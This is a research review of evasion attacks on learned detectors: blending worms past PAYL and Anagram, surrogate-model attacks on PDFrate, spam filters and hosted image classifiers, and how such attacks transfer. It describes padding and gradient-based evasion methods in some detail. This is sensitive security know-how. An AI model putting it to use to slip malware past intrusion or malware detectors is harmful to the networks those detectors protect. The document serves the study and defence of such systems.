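The researchers did not vary the attacker's knowledge of the algorithm, so the results don't show how much the attack depended on it. They considered this knowledge an enormous advantage and suggested adding randomness to the detector to remove it. They also tested only one attack on one network, so the results show that this kind of transfer was possible under a range of thresholds and packet lengths, but not how often attacks in general would succeed.

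### Claims about other detectors

Wang, Cretu and Stolfo had already presented a newer version of PAYL in *Anomalous Payload-based Worm Detection and Signature Generation* (2005), but Fogla and colleagues tested their attack only on the 2004 design. They believed it would also work on the newer version if the attacker used that version's learning algorithm and captured more traffic.

The newer PAYL could be considerably harder to evade because it can store several profiles for the same payload length, where the original stored one. Suppose a certain byte makes up 20% of half the normal packets and 60% of the other half. The original PAYL would store an average of 40%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. An attack packet in which that byte made up 40% would match the average exactly, although no normal packet has that proportion. A detector with a separate profile for each group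 could flag the packet because it fits neither.

An attacker who knew about the separate profiles could imitate one of them instead. The attacker would have to sort the captured packets into groups and collect enough from the chosen group to estimate its frequencies. Packets within each group would also vary less, so the detector could use a lower threshold, which would make errors in the attacker's estimate matter more. Fogla and colleagues expected the attack to take only a little longer, but they did not measure how much traffic it would need or how often it would succeed.

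The newer PAYL also compares suspicious packets entering a network with suspicious packets leaving it, since a worm sends out copies of itself after infecting a computer. Fogla and colleagues argued that this would not affect a blended attack, because PAYL would not flag it as suspicious. The argument depends on the attack getting past the new profiles, which they had not tested.

The researchers also predicted that it might be "fairly easy" to devise blending methods for other detectors that rely on packet statistics. The results for PAYL make this plausible, but each detector would need its own method, and the experiment did not include any of them. The researchers also did not test packets blended for PAYL on another kind of detector. Fogla's thesis, *Improving the Efficiency and Robustness of Intrusion Detection Systems*, includes the PAYL study and still describes success against the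 newer version as a belief.

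## What happened when the detector differed from the attacker's model?

Fogla and colleagues gave their attacker PAYL's algorithm and withheld only its stored profile and exact threshold. Defences proposed from 2006 onwards allow a harder test because they also measure something the attacker did not plan for. An experimenter can replay an attack built for PAYL against the new detector, or let the attacker rebuild it for that detector. If the replayed attack fails, it did not transfer, but an attacker who knew about the change might still evade the new detector.

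### Byte pairs with a secret gap

Fogla and colleagues proposed some countermeasures. One was to run several detectors with independent features, so that an attack would have to get past all or most of them. Another was to make part of the detector random, for which they cited a personal communication from Stolfo, one of PAYL's designers.

The randomised detector would count pairs of bytes that have ν other bytes between them, whereas 2-gram PAYL counts pairs of adjacent bytes. The defender picks ν at random before training and keeps it secret. In the string abcd, the pairs are ab, bc and cd if ν is 0, ac and bd if ν is 1, and ad if ν is 2. There are 65,536 possible pairs whatever the gap, so the detector is no more complex than 2-gram PAYL.

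An attack that looks normal at one gap between bytes can look abnormal at another. The strings abaca and acaba contain the same adjacent pairs (ab, ba, ac and ca), so 2-gram PAYL can't distinguish them. With a gap of one byte, the first string contains the pair bc and the second contains cb. If only bc occurs in normal traffic, a detector using that gap can flag the second string.

An attacker could guess a single secret gap, so Fogla and colleagues suggested using several at once. If a defender uses three of ten possible gaps, there are 120 combinations, and the attacker also has to find a packet that looks normal at all three. The work of running the detector grows in proportion to the number of gaps. They reported preliminary results on how well such models describe traffic, but did not try to blend an attack against the models.

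### Several detectors at once

Perdisci, Gu and Lee combined the two suggestions in *Using an Ensemble of One-Class SVM Classifiers to Harden Payload-based Anomaly Detection*. Perdisci and Lee had also worked on the blending attack. Their system measures pairs of bytes separated by gaps of several sizes and trains a separate detector for each gap size. Because 65,536 features are too many to model accurately, it first merges them into a smaller number of clusters, using a method from text classification.

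Each detector is a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around normal examples without needing examples of attacks. It accepts a packet z if

Σᵢ αᵢ exp(−γ‖xᵢ − z‖²) ≥ ρ

Here the xᵢ are packets from the training data, the αᵢ are their weights, and γ controls how quickly similarity falls with distance. The detector therefore checks whether a new packet is close enough to stored packets, whereas PAYL checks whether the packet is close to an average.

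This helps with the earlier example of a byte that makes up 20% of some normal packets and 60% of others. If the detector has stored one packet of each kind with equal weight and γ is 50, a new packet with 20% of that byte scores about 0.50, and one with the average, 40%, scores about 0.14. With a threshold of 0.3, the detector would accept the first and reject the second.

Perdisci and colleagues combined the detectors by majority vote. They expected the different gaps to capture some of the information in longer sequences, because the frequency of a spaced pair is a sum over everything that could fill the gap:

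p(a, any byte, c) = Σ_b p(abc)

An attacker could also use this sum. A packet with the right frequencies of all five-byte sequences has nearly the right frequencies of byte pairs at every gap from 0 to 3, so the attacker would not need to know which gaps the defender had chosen. However, the fixed parts of an exploit make such a close match difficult.

The system later became McPAD, published in 2009. Lecture slides from Stanford University list several rules for combining McPAD's detectors, including majority voting and taking the lowest of their probabilities. With 11 detectors, an attacker must evade six to get past a majority vote, while under the lowest-probability rule a single detector can raise the alarm if its probability is low enough. The second rule is harder to evade, but it also lets any one detector cause a false alarm.

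If one packet in 100,000 is an attack, a false positive rate of 0.1% produces about 100 false alarms for every real attack, and a rate of 0.001% produces about one. McPAD was designed for rates that low, and in some cases it still detected a relatively large share of advanced blending attacks. If those attacks were built to match PAYL's profile, McPAD's success would show that they did not transfer, but it would not show that McPAD is hard to evade. Only attacks blended to match all of McPAD's detectors would test that.

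### Sequences the detector has never seen

PAYL's own designers also looked for a replacement. Wang, Parekh and Stolfo, in *Anagram*, wrote that most researchers, themselves included, had suspected that mimicry would easily defeat PAYL. Their new detector, Anagram, uses longer n-grams and doesn't count how often each one occurs. It stores every distinct n-gram from normal traffic and scores a new packet by the share it has not seen before:

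score = number of unseen n-grams / total number of n-grams

A packet with 1,000 n-grams, 150 of them unseen, scores 0.15.

Ignoring frequencies loses little, because most long n-grams are too rare for their frequencies to mean much. In 90 hours of web traffic, about a third of the distinct 5-grams occurred only once. Wang and colleagues compared a model that used frequencies with one that only recorded presence, testing both on several real worms and other attacks. They counted an attack as detected if Anagram flagged at least 80% of its packets. When set to catch every attack with 5-grams, the frequency model had a false positive rate of 0.089%, compared with 0.006% for the presence model. On one of the department's web servers, a rate of 0.01% meant about one alert an hour.

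Anagram keeps its n-grams in a Bloom filter, a compact table that stores a few bits for each item instead of the item itself. Lookups always find an n-gram that was stored, but they occasionally match one that wasn't. Anagram also has a second table of n-grams from known attacks and viruses, and gives extra weight to n-grams that appear in it but not in the first.

The detector depends heavily on clean training data. If an attack appears in the training traffic even once, the detector treats its n-grams as normal. Wang and colleagues found that training beyond a certain point raised the false positive rate, even after they had removed known attacks.

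### Replaying the worm and changing its padding

Wang and colleagues obtained the program behind Kolesnikov and Lee's blended worm from Lee's group. They reported that Anagram could easily detect every variant of the original worm, because the worm's padding matched the frequencies of single bytes but not their order. Padding drawn at random from 60 common byte values can form about 778 million different 5-grams, most of which will never have occurred in normal traffic. CRM114 may have resisted random common words for a similar reason.

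This was a replay, so it shows that an attack built for PAYL did not transfer to a detector with different features. The researchers then gave the attacker some knowledge of Anagram and padded the worm with the target site's long web addresses, which consist of normal n-grams. They tested versions with 10 or 100 packets.

| Packet length | Padding per packet, 10 packets | Padding per packet, 100 packets |
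|---|---|---|
| 418 bytes | 125 | 149 |
| 730 bytes | 437 | 461 |
| 1,460 bytes | 1,167 | 1,191 |

The padding lowered the scores considerably, but Anagram still caught every version. Using ten times as many packets freed only 24 bytes in each, which suggests that every packet had to carry most of the remaining 269 bytes. Even in the longest packets, those 269 bytes took up 18% of the space. Catching the hardest version raised the false positive rate to about 0.1%, or roughly ten false alerts an hour on that server.

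The attacker in this test had rebuilt only the padding. The worm's encrypted code still contained unfamiliar sequences, and the researchers did not try to encode it using familiar ones. Their conclusion that Anagram "raises the bar" for attackers is fair for a partly rebuilt attack.

They also suggested that an attacker who can't observe the target's traffic might learn from another site's instead. They considered it an open question whether the normal traffic of two sites is similar enough for this to work.

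### A secret mask

Wang and colleagues also added a secret to Anagram, a random mask that divides each packet into two parts. The detector scores the parts separately and uses the higher score. If most of the unfamiliar bytes fall into one part, the padding in the other part no longer dilutes them. Each piece of the mask covers at least 10 bytes so that most n-grams stay intact, and neither part can be more than twice as large as the other.

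These limits also restrict how much the mask can help. Suppose a packet has 900 n-grams and 90 of them are unfamiliar, for a score of 0.10. At worst for the attacker, all 90 fall into a part with 300 n-grams, which then scores 0.30. Apart from effects where the pieces meet, the mask can at most triple the score. So an attacker with enough room for padding could keep the ordinary score below a third of the threshold and ignore the mask.

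The researchers tested ten random masks for each n-gram length. On average, false positive rates were similar to those without a mask, but they varied more, especially for short n-grams. These tests used the ordinary attack traces, so they show how the mask affects accuracy against ordinary attacks but not how well it resists an attack designed to get around it. The researchers also wrote that a version of PAYL with secret partitions had stopped the mimicry attack, but left the details to a later report.

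*Randomized Anagram revisited* (Pastrana, Orfila and colleagues, 2014) showed that an attacker who can send Anagram inputs of their choosing for a short time can recover its secret mask. The paper reported that evasion then becomes easier than it would be with no mask at all. One possible reason is that the detector no longer checks the original sequence of bytes where the mask cuts the packet, so an attacker who knows the cuts can place unfamiliar sequences across them. The paper also proposed a simple countermeasure. *Key-Recovery Attacks on KIDS, a Keyed Anomaly Detection System* (Tapiador, Orfila and colleagues, 2015) examined another detector that relied on a secret.

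### Rebuilding the attack for Anagram

Song, Locasto and colleagues (2009), a team that included Stolfo, tested Anagram more completely in *On the infeasibility of modeling polymorphic shellcode*. They gave the attacker normal requests to two university web servers, collected in one day, with about 5,500 for one server and 3,700 for the other. They encoded the attack as text and tried two ways of generating padding with familiar n-grams.

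The first method writes the padding one byte at a time, choosing each byte according to how often it follows the previous ones in normal traffic. For 5-grams, an exact table of these frequencies would need over a trillion entries. The researchers approximated it by multiplying four simpler probabilities, one for each of the four preceding bytes:

p(x₅ | x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄) ≈ p(x₅ | x₄) p(x₅ | x₃) p(x₅ | x₂) p(x₅ | x₁)

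The padding looked like fragments of web addresses, with words running into each other, as in "grapeople". It got the attack past Anagram when Anagram used n-grams of up to three bytes. At five bytes the approximation was too crude, and adding more padding made the attack less like normal traffic.

The second method copies whole tokens from the captured requests, preferring those whose sequences are most typical of the traffic, and joins them together. With enough of this padding, the attack also got past the 5-gram version. Building a dictionary of several thousand tokens took about 45 seconds for each server. Webb and colleagues had found something similar when they mixed spam with passages of real mail, which also kept natural sequences intact.

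The encoded attack was about 800 bytes long, so it needed at least two packets to leave room for padding. If the attack is split evenly between two 1,500-byte packets, it takes up about 27% of each. Song and colleagues used a threshold of up to 25%, so the attack could pass only if some of its own n-grams were also familiar.

This 25% threshold helps reconcile the two studies. The longest packets of Wang and colleagues' padded worm had unfamiliar code in about 18% of their bytes, so they might well have passed at 25%. Anagram caught them at a lower threshold, which produced more false alarms. Song and colleagues therefore showed that a rebuilt attack could beat Anagram at a lenient setting, and they don't mention a secret mask in their description of the test.

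The copying method worked equally well on both servers with the same algorithm, but the attacker built a new dictionary for each. Nobody tested whether an attack padded for the first server would also pass at the second. The researchers also do not report training Anagram and the attacker on separate requests, which Fogla and colleagues had done with PAYL, so the result may understate how much padding an attacker with different traffic would need.

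### A hard problem with easy cases

If an attacker has to rebuild the attack for every new detector, the difficulty of rebuilding it could be a defence. Fogla and Lee (2006), in *Evading Network Anomaly Detection Systems*, studied how hard this rebuilding is in general. They described detectors as finite automata, which are sets of states with permitted moves between them. The automaton reads a packet byte by byte, and each byte has to match a permitted move. The 1-gram version of PAYL has a single state and one move for each normal byte value, labelled with that value's frequency.

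The attacker looks for an encryption key such that the automaton accepts both the key and the encrypted attack. Fogla and Lee proved that this problem is NP-complete for two simple kinds of encryption, the byte substitution used in the earlier attack on PAYL and bitwise XOR with a repeating key.

For the substitution case, they showed how to turn any instance of 3-SAT, a well-known logic puzzle, into a blending problem. The goal in 3-SAT is to find true or false values that satisfy a list of conditions such as "A or B or C". Each variable becomes an attack byte with two possible replacements, one for true and one for false. Seven of the eight ways to fill in a condition satisfy it, so the corresponding part of the automaton has seven permitted paths. The encrypted attack gets through the whole automaton only if its replacements satisfy every condition. A fast method for every blending problem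 would therefore also solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly, which nobody knows how to do.

But this result only means that some combinations of detector and attack are hard in the worst case, and the ones in the proof come from logic puzzles, not network traffic. An attacker who faces an ordinary detector also doesn't need the best possible match, only one that scores below the threshold. The attacker can search for it on their own computer, using the artificial profile, so none of the failed attempts reach the target.

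Fogla and Lee showed how to hand the search to existing software. If the automaton only permits or forbids moves, the problem can become a satisfiability problem, the general form of the logic puzzle. If the moves also have frequencies, it becomes an integer linear program, in which a solver chooses whole numbers that make a sum as small as possible. Here each variable is 1 if the solution uses a particular move and 0 if it does not, and the sum is roughly

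Σₜ κₜ |pₜ − nₜ / L| + w × (number of forbidden moves)

where pₜ is the normal frequency of move t, nₜ is how often the attack uses it, L is the length of the key and encrypted attack together, and κₜ and w are weights.

This experiment used the same traffic and attack as the earlier blending experiment. With a 64-byte XOR key and 86 normal byte values, there are about 10¹²⁴ possible keys. The solver took 6.5 seconds on average for the 1-gram problem and came within 0.2% of the best possible solution. With byte substitution, two packets of 730 bytes were enough to evade 1-gram PAYL at a false positive rate of 1%. XOR matched normal traffic less well, and its scores at the two shorter packet lengths were at least twice those for substitution.

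For 2-grams, Fogla and Lee used hill climbing, which starts from a random key, changes one part at a time to whatever lowers the score most, and restarts from a partly random key when it gets stuck. The search took about ten minutes with substitution and a little over an hour with XOR. The smallest attack that evaded 2-gram PAYL used three packets of 730 bytes. Song and colleagues later wrote that the time and memory their own approximate method needs grow only in proportion to n-gram length.

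Fogla and Lee wrote that their framework could describe several other detectors, including NETAD, but they ran experiments only on PAYL. The framework is a general way to rebuild attacks once the attacker knows the detector, and it provides little evidence on whether a packet built for PAYL would also get past NETAD.

### Learning from the attacks

Fogla and Lee also used the framework to propose a way to improve the detector. The defender generates many blended attacks, finds features that add a lot to the scores of normal packets but little to those of the attacks, and has the detector ignore them. Suppose a normal packet scores 100 and a blended one scores 90, and one feature contributes 30 to the normal packet's score and 5 to the blended one's. Without that feature, the scores become 70 and 85, and a threshold of 80 separates them. Fogla and Lee expected this to catch new attacks that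 resembled the generated ones, but had not yet tested it in detail.

Song and colleagues were much more pessimistic about learning what attacks look like. An encrypted attack needs a short decoder to restore its code, and the decoder itself must stay unencrypted, so it is the obvious part for a detector to recognise. They generated 10,000 decoders with each of six programs that disguise attack code, and measured how much the decoders varied. Their score is the spread of the byte values multiplied by the average difference between decoders, divided by the same product for random bytes.

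| Program | Variation (random bytes = 1.00) |
|---|---|
| ADMmutate | 0.96 |
| CLET | 0.69 |
| Shikata Ga Nai | 0.67 |
| Jumpcall Additive | 0.46 |
| Fnstenv Mov | 0.10 |
| Call4dWord | 0.08 |

Some programs left obvious patterns, but the patterns differed between programs, so a signature learned from one program's decoders would not work on another's. The researchers concluded that modelling this kind of code with signatures, or with certain types of statistical model, is probably intractable.

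The scores are weaker evidence for this than they look, because a few bytes that never change can identify a decoder even when most of its bytes vary widely. CLET scored 0.69, yet every decoder it produced contained the same nine-byte string, which is enough to identify it. But the researchers also built a program that hid CLET's decoder with ADMmutate, and its outputs shared only a four-byte pattern, which is too short to make a useful signature.

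They recommended modelling a site's normal traffic instead, and sending anything unusual to a heavily monitored copy of the server that can check whether it is an attack. Wang and colleagues had proposed the same arrangement for Anagram. Because a false alarm then only slows a request down, the detector can use a threshold close to zero. Wang and colleagues estimated that this would flag 10% to 25% of packets. They also estimated that if the monitored server were 20% slower, flagging about 10% of packets would raise the average response time by 1%. Their own formula gives an increase of 2%, or 5% if 25% of packets are flagged.

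A near-zero threshold removes most of the benefit of padding, because a few unfamiliar n-grams are enough to divert a packet. To get past it, an attacker would have to write the exploit itself almost entirely in sequences the target has already seen. Neither the padded worm nor Song and colleagues' attacks did that.

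## What did these attacks anticipate about black-box evasion?

In 2004 Graham-Cumming trained a second filter on POPFile's decisions and used it to find words that POPFile accepted. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) used a similar method against image classifiers that companies hosted online. The attacker could send the target any image and see the label it returned, but knew nothing about the target's structure or training data.

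### A second filter and a substitute network

The attacker starts with a small set of images, such as 100 handwritten digits, and asks the target to label them. The attacker then trains a neural network on the answers. The paper calls this network a substitute, and it is a surrogate in the sense used so far. To choose the next queries, the attacker changes every pixel of each image by a small step λ:

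new image = x + λ × sign(∂F_y / ∂x)

Here y is the label that the target gave to image x, and F_y is the substitute's output for that label. The derivative shows which way to change each pixel to raise that output. The new images double the size of the set, the target labels them, and the attacker retrains the substitute. After six rounds, 100 images have become 6,400.

The attacker then uses the substitute to alter other images. The main method shifts each pixel, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), by a fixed amount ε in whichever direction increases the substitute's error. At ε = 0.3, a network hosted by the company MetaMind misclassified 84.24% of the altered digits. That substitute had started from 150 images in a standard collection. When the researchers started from 100 digits they had drawn with a laptop trackpad, the rate was 78.72%.

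Graham-Cumming's attack has the same two main parts, but its queries began as random words. Papernot and colleagues also tried queries made with random noise, but their substitutes could not learn from them, probably because noise doesn't resemble real images. They instead focused their queries where the substitute's output was changing. Lowd and Meek's FindWitness procedure had a related purpose.

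The surrogates were also used differently. Graham-Cumming extracted a short list of words from his to use against one recipient's filter, while the later attackers kept the whole model and used it to calculate a separate change for each of 10,000 images.

Papernot and colleagues described their tests as the first properly blinded experiments on adversarial examples as a security risk. MetaMind chose and trained the network, but the researchers had uploaded the training images themselves. The 2007 Gmail test by Karlberger and colleagues was more blind in this respect, because Google had also chosen the training mail, but the attack had a much smaller effect.

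The 2016 paper also attacked models hosted by Amazon and Google, using logistic regression as the substitute and only 800 queries. Amazon's model misclassified 96.19% of the altered images and Google's misclassified 88.94%. Amazon's documentation indicated that its model was also a logistic regression, so the higher figure describes transfer between two models of the same type. Both targets also misclassified about 8% of unaltered test images, so up to eight percentage points of each result may be errors the model would have made anyway. Karlberger and colleagues had counted such errors separately by sending the unaltered spam through each filter first.

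### Surrogates trained on the attacker's own data

An attacker who cannot send thousands of queries needs another source of data. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013) studied an attacker who knows the target's features and type of classifier but has neither the trained model nor its training data. They suggested that this attacker could capture network traffic, or collect legitimate mail and spam from elsewhere. Fogla and colleagues had built their artificial profile from captured traffic, and Lowd and Meek had used public text and spam for their frequency-ratio lists.

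The attacker trains a surrogate on this data and looks for the input x that minimises the surrogate's score, ĝ(x), without moving further than a set distance from the original attack x⁰:

minimise ĝ(x), subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max

The search uses gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the features in the direction that lowers the score fastest. It continues after the input crosses the threshold, because the target's owner could catch an input that barely crosses by adjusting the threshold slightly. A spammer who adds more good words than it takes to fool a surrogate has the same kind of safety margin.

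Biggio and colleagues tested the attack on classifiers that detect malicious PDF files by counting about 100 keywords in the file's structure. The attacker could add keywords but not remove any. When the attacker had full knowledge of a linear support vector machine (a classifier that uses a weighted sum), adding 5 to 10 keywords was almost always enough to evade it at a false positive rate of 0.5%. When the attacker instead used a surrogate trained on 100 files, a fifth as many as the target was trained on, the attack succeeded only slightly less often.

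Against a model that computes a weighted sum, this attack closely resembles adding good words to spam. It raises the count of the keyword with the most favourable weight up to a limit, then moves on to the next keyword. The main difference is that repeating a keyword helped this attack, whereas Lowd and Meek's filters ignored repeated words.

The target labelled the 100 files, but the researchers got similar results with the true labels because the targets had classified almost all the files correctly. If a target is that accurate, an attacker who has labelled data gains little from querying it. Queries should matter more when the target has learned something that outsiders wouldn't guess, as POPFile had with "Berkshire".

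Biggio and colleagues also noticed that a surrogate can be badly wrong about inputs unlike any it was trained on. They therefore added a term that rewards similarity to known legitimate files:

minimise ĝ(x) − (λ/n) Σᵢ k((x − xᵢ)/h)

The xᵢ are n legitimate files, k is a measure of similarity that falls with distance, h sets how quickly it falls, and λ weights the whole term. They called this the mimicry component and compared its effect with that of polymorphic blending, citing Fogla and colleagues. The component slowed the attack against linear classifiers but was often essential against neural networks, because their score was nearly flat far from the boundary and gave the search no direction to follow.

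### An attack on a working PDF classifier

In these tests, the surrogate and the target were the same type of classifier. In *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier* (2014), Šrndić and Laskov removed that condition and attacked PDFrate, a service that was already online. PDFrate classified PDF files with a random forest of 1,000 decision trees and reported the share of trees that classified a file as malicious.

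PDFrate used 202 features, and its designers had published descriptions of 135. Šrndić and Laskov could change 68 of these, though they could only increase about half of the 68. They wrote the changes into a gap in the file that PDFrate reads but PDF viewers skip, so the malicious code still worked. Similarly, a spammer who adds good words to an email leaves the original sales pitch intact.

The researchers varied what else the attacker knew. An attacker without PDFrate's training data used about 10,000 other files from web searches and a virus-scanning service. An attacker who did not know the algorithm trained a support vector machine as the surrogate. In all cases the attacker could prepare offline and submit only the finished file.

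The attacks started with 100 malicious files that PDFrate had already seen in training, nearly all of which scored 100%. The attacker who knew only the features used the gradient method on the support vector machine and reduced the median score to about a third. An attacker who also knew the training data and algorithm reduced it to 28%. At a threshold of 50%, at least three quarters of the files would have passed in five of the six attacks, though PDFrate did not set a threshold.

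Šrndić and Laskov concluded that knowledge of the features mattered most. Their experiment supports this only indirectly, because every attacker in it knew most of the features. They did not measure how much worse an attacker would do without that knowledge.

The surrogate, a support vector machine trained on the substitute files, classified PDFrate's training files with only 61% accuracy and labeled more than a quarter of the 100 attack files harmless before they were modified. An attack can evidently transfer from a model that is a poor copy of the target overall.

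An attacker who relies on a surrogate can still overestimate how well an attack will do. When the attacker knew the algorithm but not the training data, the altered files had a median score of about 18% on the attacker's own random forest and 37% on PDFrate. With the real training data, the medians were almost equal, at 29% and 28%. Fogla and colleagues had similarly found that their blended packets scored higher on PAYL than on the artificial profile.

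The table compares the three later attacks with their closest predecessors.

| Attack | Data behind the surrogate | Source of the labels | How the attacker chose the change | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graham-Cumming (2004) | Spam with added words | The target | Words that helped messages get delivered | One user's POPFile |
| Papernot and colleagues (2016) | Images made from a small first set | The target | Gradient of the substitute | Hosted image classifiers |
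| Fogla and colleagues (2006) | Captured traffic | None needed | Matching byte frequencies | PAYL, trained on other traffic |
| Biggio and colleagues (2013) | 100 PDF files | The target, or true labels | Gradient, with or without mimicry | Same type of classifier, other data |
| Lowd and Meek's frequency ratios (2005) | Public text and spam | Where the text came from | Ranking words by ratio | Naive Bayes and maxent |
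| Šrndić and Laskov (2014) | About 10,000 PDF files | Where the files came from | Gradient, or copying harmless files | Random forest |

Attacks that use frequency-ratio word lists least resemble later black-box evasion. Like the offline attacks on PDFrate, they need no queries, but they add the same words to every spam message, whereas the later methods tailor the change to each input.

### What the early work lacked

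No study before 2010 tried every combination of several source models and several targets. Jorgensen and colleagues tested one word list on many filters, and Karlberger and colleagues used one filter's probabilities against two others. In a later study of transferability, Papernot and colleagues made adversarial examples for five types of model and tested each set on all five, and on the five voting together. Transfer was uneven. A support vector machine misclassified 91.43% of the examples made for logistic regression, while the neural network misclassified only 0.82% of those made for one source model.

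The comparison in this grid is somewhat uneven. The researchers adjusted most of the attacks to make changes of similar size, averaging 11.5% by their measure, but they could not do this for decision trees, where the changes averaged 1.05%. The smaller changes may partly explain a low rate for examples made on a decision tree.

The early studies also had no common measure of transfer. Depending on the experiment, they counted added words, packets or missed messages, or reported anomaly scores. Researchers can use a transfer rate to compare different pairs of models if they keep the input changes similar in size and account for the errors the models make on unchanged inputs.

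These attacks also lacked gradient-based search, though spammers needed it less. The gradient of a weighted sum is the list of weights, which is the same for every message. Lowd and Meek's Best-N attack ranked the strongest weights from labels alone, which gave it much of the information a gradient would have provided. In a nonlinear classifier, the effect of one feature depends on the others, so no single ranking works for every input. Fogla and Lee's hill climbing dealt with a similar problem for byte pairs without using derivatives.

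Early researchers could only partly explain why two models would make the same errors. Karlberger and colleagues argued that filters learn the same bad words because spammers send the same messages to everyone. This makes sense for words, but it doesn't explain why two image classifiers would respond similarly to a pattern of small pixel changes.

Papernot and colleagues proposed that the gradients of the substitute and target models are correlated. If two networks have the same gradient signs for an image, the attack changes the image in the same way for both. They compared the signs of nine substitutes with those of a target at each pixel, and measured how far the results differed from those expected if the signs were independent. The statistic was between 61,403 and 88,813 for the substitutes, compared with 596 for random signs. The signs agreed most often in the middle of the image, where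 the digits are.

This is good evidence of a correlation, but the size of the statistic does not predict transfer. The substitute with the lowest value had the highest transfer rate, 75.74%, compared with 61.17% for the substitute with the highest value. Substitutes with lower transfer rates also agreed with the target on fewer pixels, which fits the researchers' idea better. They offered the idea as an intuition and left a formal treatment to later work.

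### Did the early work influence the later work?

In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) argued for continuity between this early work and later research on neural networks. Their history of the field begins in 2004 with work by Dalvi and colleagues on spam filters, followed by Lowd and Meek. They wrote that researchers who studied neural networks from 2014 onwards independently rediscovered much of what security researchers already knew, including the use of surrogates. Biggio and Roli had both worked on the 2013 attack, so they were partly arguing that their own research came first.

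They called that attack the first experiment to show that adversarial examples transfer, at least when the same algorithm is trained on different data. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* credits Szegedy and colleagues instead. On the broad definition used here, both claims date the first transfer too late, because the blending attack on PAYL had already worked across a change of training data in 2006. The 2013 paper can still be credited with the first demonstration of transfer for gradient-based attacks on classifiers trained with both harmless and malicious examples.

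Biggio and Roli also credited the 2013 paper with the first evidence of transfer between learning algorithms. But the attacker in that paper always knew the target classifier's type and trained a surrogate of the same type. The attack on PDFrate is better early evidence because it transferred from a support vector machine to a random forest.

Citations link the early attacks directly to the PDF studies. The 2013 paper cites Fogla and colleagues, Dalvi and colleagues, and Lowd and Meek's theory of attack by queries. Šrndić and Laskov, who co-wrote that paper, cite the blending attack and the paper on good words in their own study. The 2016 paper on hosted classifiers cites both PDF studies but none of the early work on spam or blending, so any influence on it was probably indirect, though the researchers may have known of work they didn't cite.

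Fogla and colleagues and Lowd and Meek studied attackers who did not have the trained model, as in later black-box attacks. Even researchers who cited these studies could overlook this similarity. Šrndić and Laskov listed both among their examples when they wrote that most successful earlier attacks assumed full knowledge of the trained model.

Šrndić and Laskov also claimed to have made the first automated practical attack on a deployed classifier without knowledge of the trained model. They meant an attack on real files, not only on lists of feature values. The thesaurus attack on Gmail, seven years earlier, fits much of that description, and they did not cite it.

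According to Biggio and Roli, Szegedy and colleagues instead wanted to understand what neural networks learn, so they looked for the smallest changes that would make a network misclassify an image. They expected visible changes to objects or backgrounds and were surprised that the changes were almost imperceptible.

### Do imitation and small changes transfer for the same reason?

This difference in origin is part of a stronger argument against seeing the early attacks as forerunners of later ones. Good-word and blending attacks imitate legitimate mail or traffic, often by adding a lot of material, while the best-known image attacks change a picture so little that a person would still give it the same label.

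Attacks may succeed on two models for different reasons. If an attacker matches normal byte frequencies exactly, two detectors that measure nothing else will both accept the packet because they share the same limited set of features. But if two networks label a slightly altered stop sign as a yield sign, they share a mistake in how they use the features they have, since the pixels still contain enough information for a person to recognise the sign.

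Biggio and Roli made a similar distinction when they discussed defences. Some attacks exploit blind spots, which are regions with so little training data that a classifier can assign them to either class without affecting its training error. A better decision boundary can remove these blind spots. Other attacks have features indistinguishable from those of another class, so no learning algorithm can separate them without different features. Anagram detected the worm blended to evade PAYL because it used different features from PAYL.

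A small experiment in the 2013 paper shows both effects with handwritten digits. Biggio and colleagues altered a "3" until a classifier labelled it "7". Without the mimicry component, the result looked only slightly like a 7, but the classifier still reliably misclassified it. With mimicry, it looked like a mixture of the two digits. The attacker had full knowledge of the classifier, so the experiment doesn't show which image would have been more likely to fool a second classifier.

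Against PDFrate, an attacker who knew only the features could copy those of harmless files, which reduced the median score from nearly 100% to about 42%. The gradient method reduced it to about a third. This suggests that imitation produced most of the effect. But the copying attack also used a local classifier to pick the best of 30 versions, and the gradient attack also included mimicry, so the comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of imitation from that of the local classifier.

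The difference in the size of the changes is less sharp than the famous images suggest. Biggio and Roli called it a misconception that adversarial examples must be minimal changes, since a real attacker would rather fool the classifier with high confidence, and they noted that high-confidence attacks also transfer better. In one test by Papernot and colleagues, the transfer rate was 22.35% when each pixel moved by a quarter of its full range and 85.22% when it moved by half. Half the range exceeds the limit of 0.4 that the researchers advised so that people would not notice the change.

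The early and later attacks are therefore much more alike in how they were carried out than in why they worked. An attacker could use the same surrogate to find a blind spot or to imitate harmless inputs, and a high transfer rate alone is not enough to tell which happened.

### Which early lessons held up?

Having different training data was a fairly small obstacle for attackers in the later experiments, as it had been in the attack on PAYL. The gradient attack on PDFrate reduced the median score to about 34% when the surrogate was trained on substitute files, and to 29% when it was trained on the real training data. The surrogate did not have to be accurate either. In a test on traffic signs, attacks from a surrogate that classified 60.12% of signs correctly transferred at least about as well as attacks from one that classified 71.42% correctly.

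Differences between models mattered more. Papernot and colleagues tried several substitute designs against one neural network. They reported that the design had a limited impact, but the transfer rates in one comparison ranged from 75.74% for a copy of the target's design to 43.48% for a substitute without convolutional layers. These layers look for the same small patterns all over an image. With large enough pixel changes, the other designs all reached rates between about 72% and 80%. Lowd and Meek's figures had suggested a similar trade-off, in which an attacker who knew less about the filter could compensate by adding more words.

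Voting among different models helped only partly. In the transferability study by Papernot and colleagues, the group of five models still misclassified 44.14% of the examples made for logistic regression, about half the rate for the support vector machine or the decision tree alone. Fogla and colleagues had recommended several detectors with independent features, but all five models in this group used the same pixels as input.

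The early experiments remain the more direct evidence on how differences in features affect transfer. The 2013 surrogates counted the same kind of keywords as their targets, and the image attacks used the same pixels as their targets. The attacker knew 135 of PDFrate's features but could not see the other 67. CRM114 and Anagram, by contrast, used different kinds of features from simpler systems, and both resisted attacks that worked elsewhere.

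Biggio and Roli explained why even an attacker who supposedly has no knowledge of the target must at least know what kind of change it can detect. If a malware detector monitors what a program does when it runs, for example, adding code that never runs won't change the detector's decision.

Retraining had the weakness Jorgensen and colleagues had warned about. PDFrate's designers had proposed adding examples of an expected attack to the training data. Šrndić and Laskov confirmed that this worked against the expected attack, but detection accuracy fell below 10% against their own copying attack.

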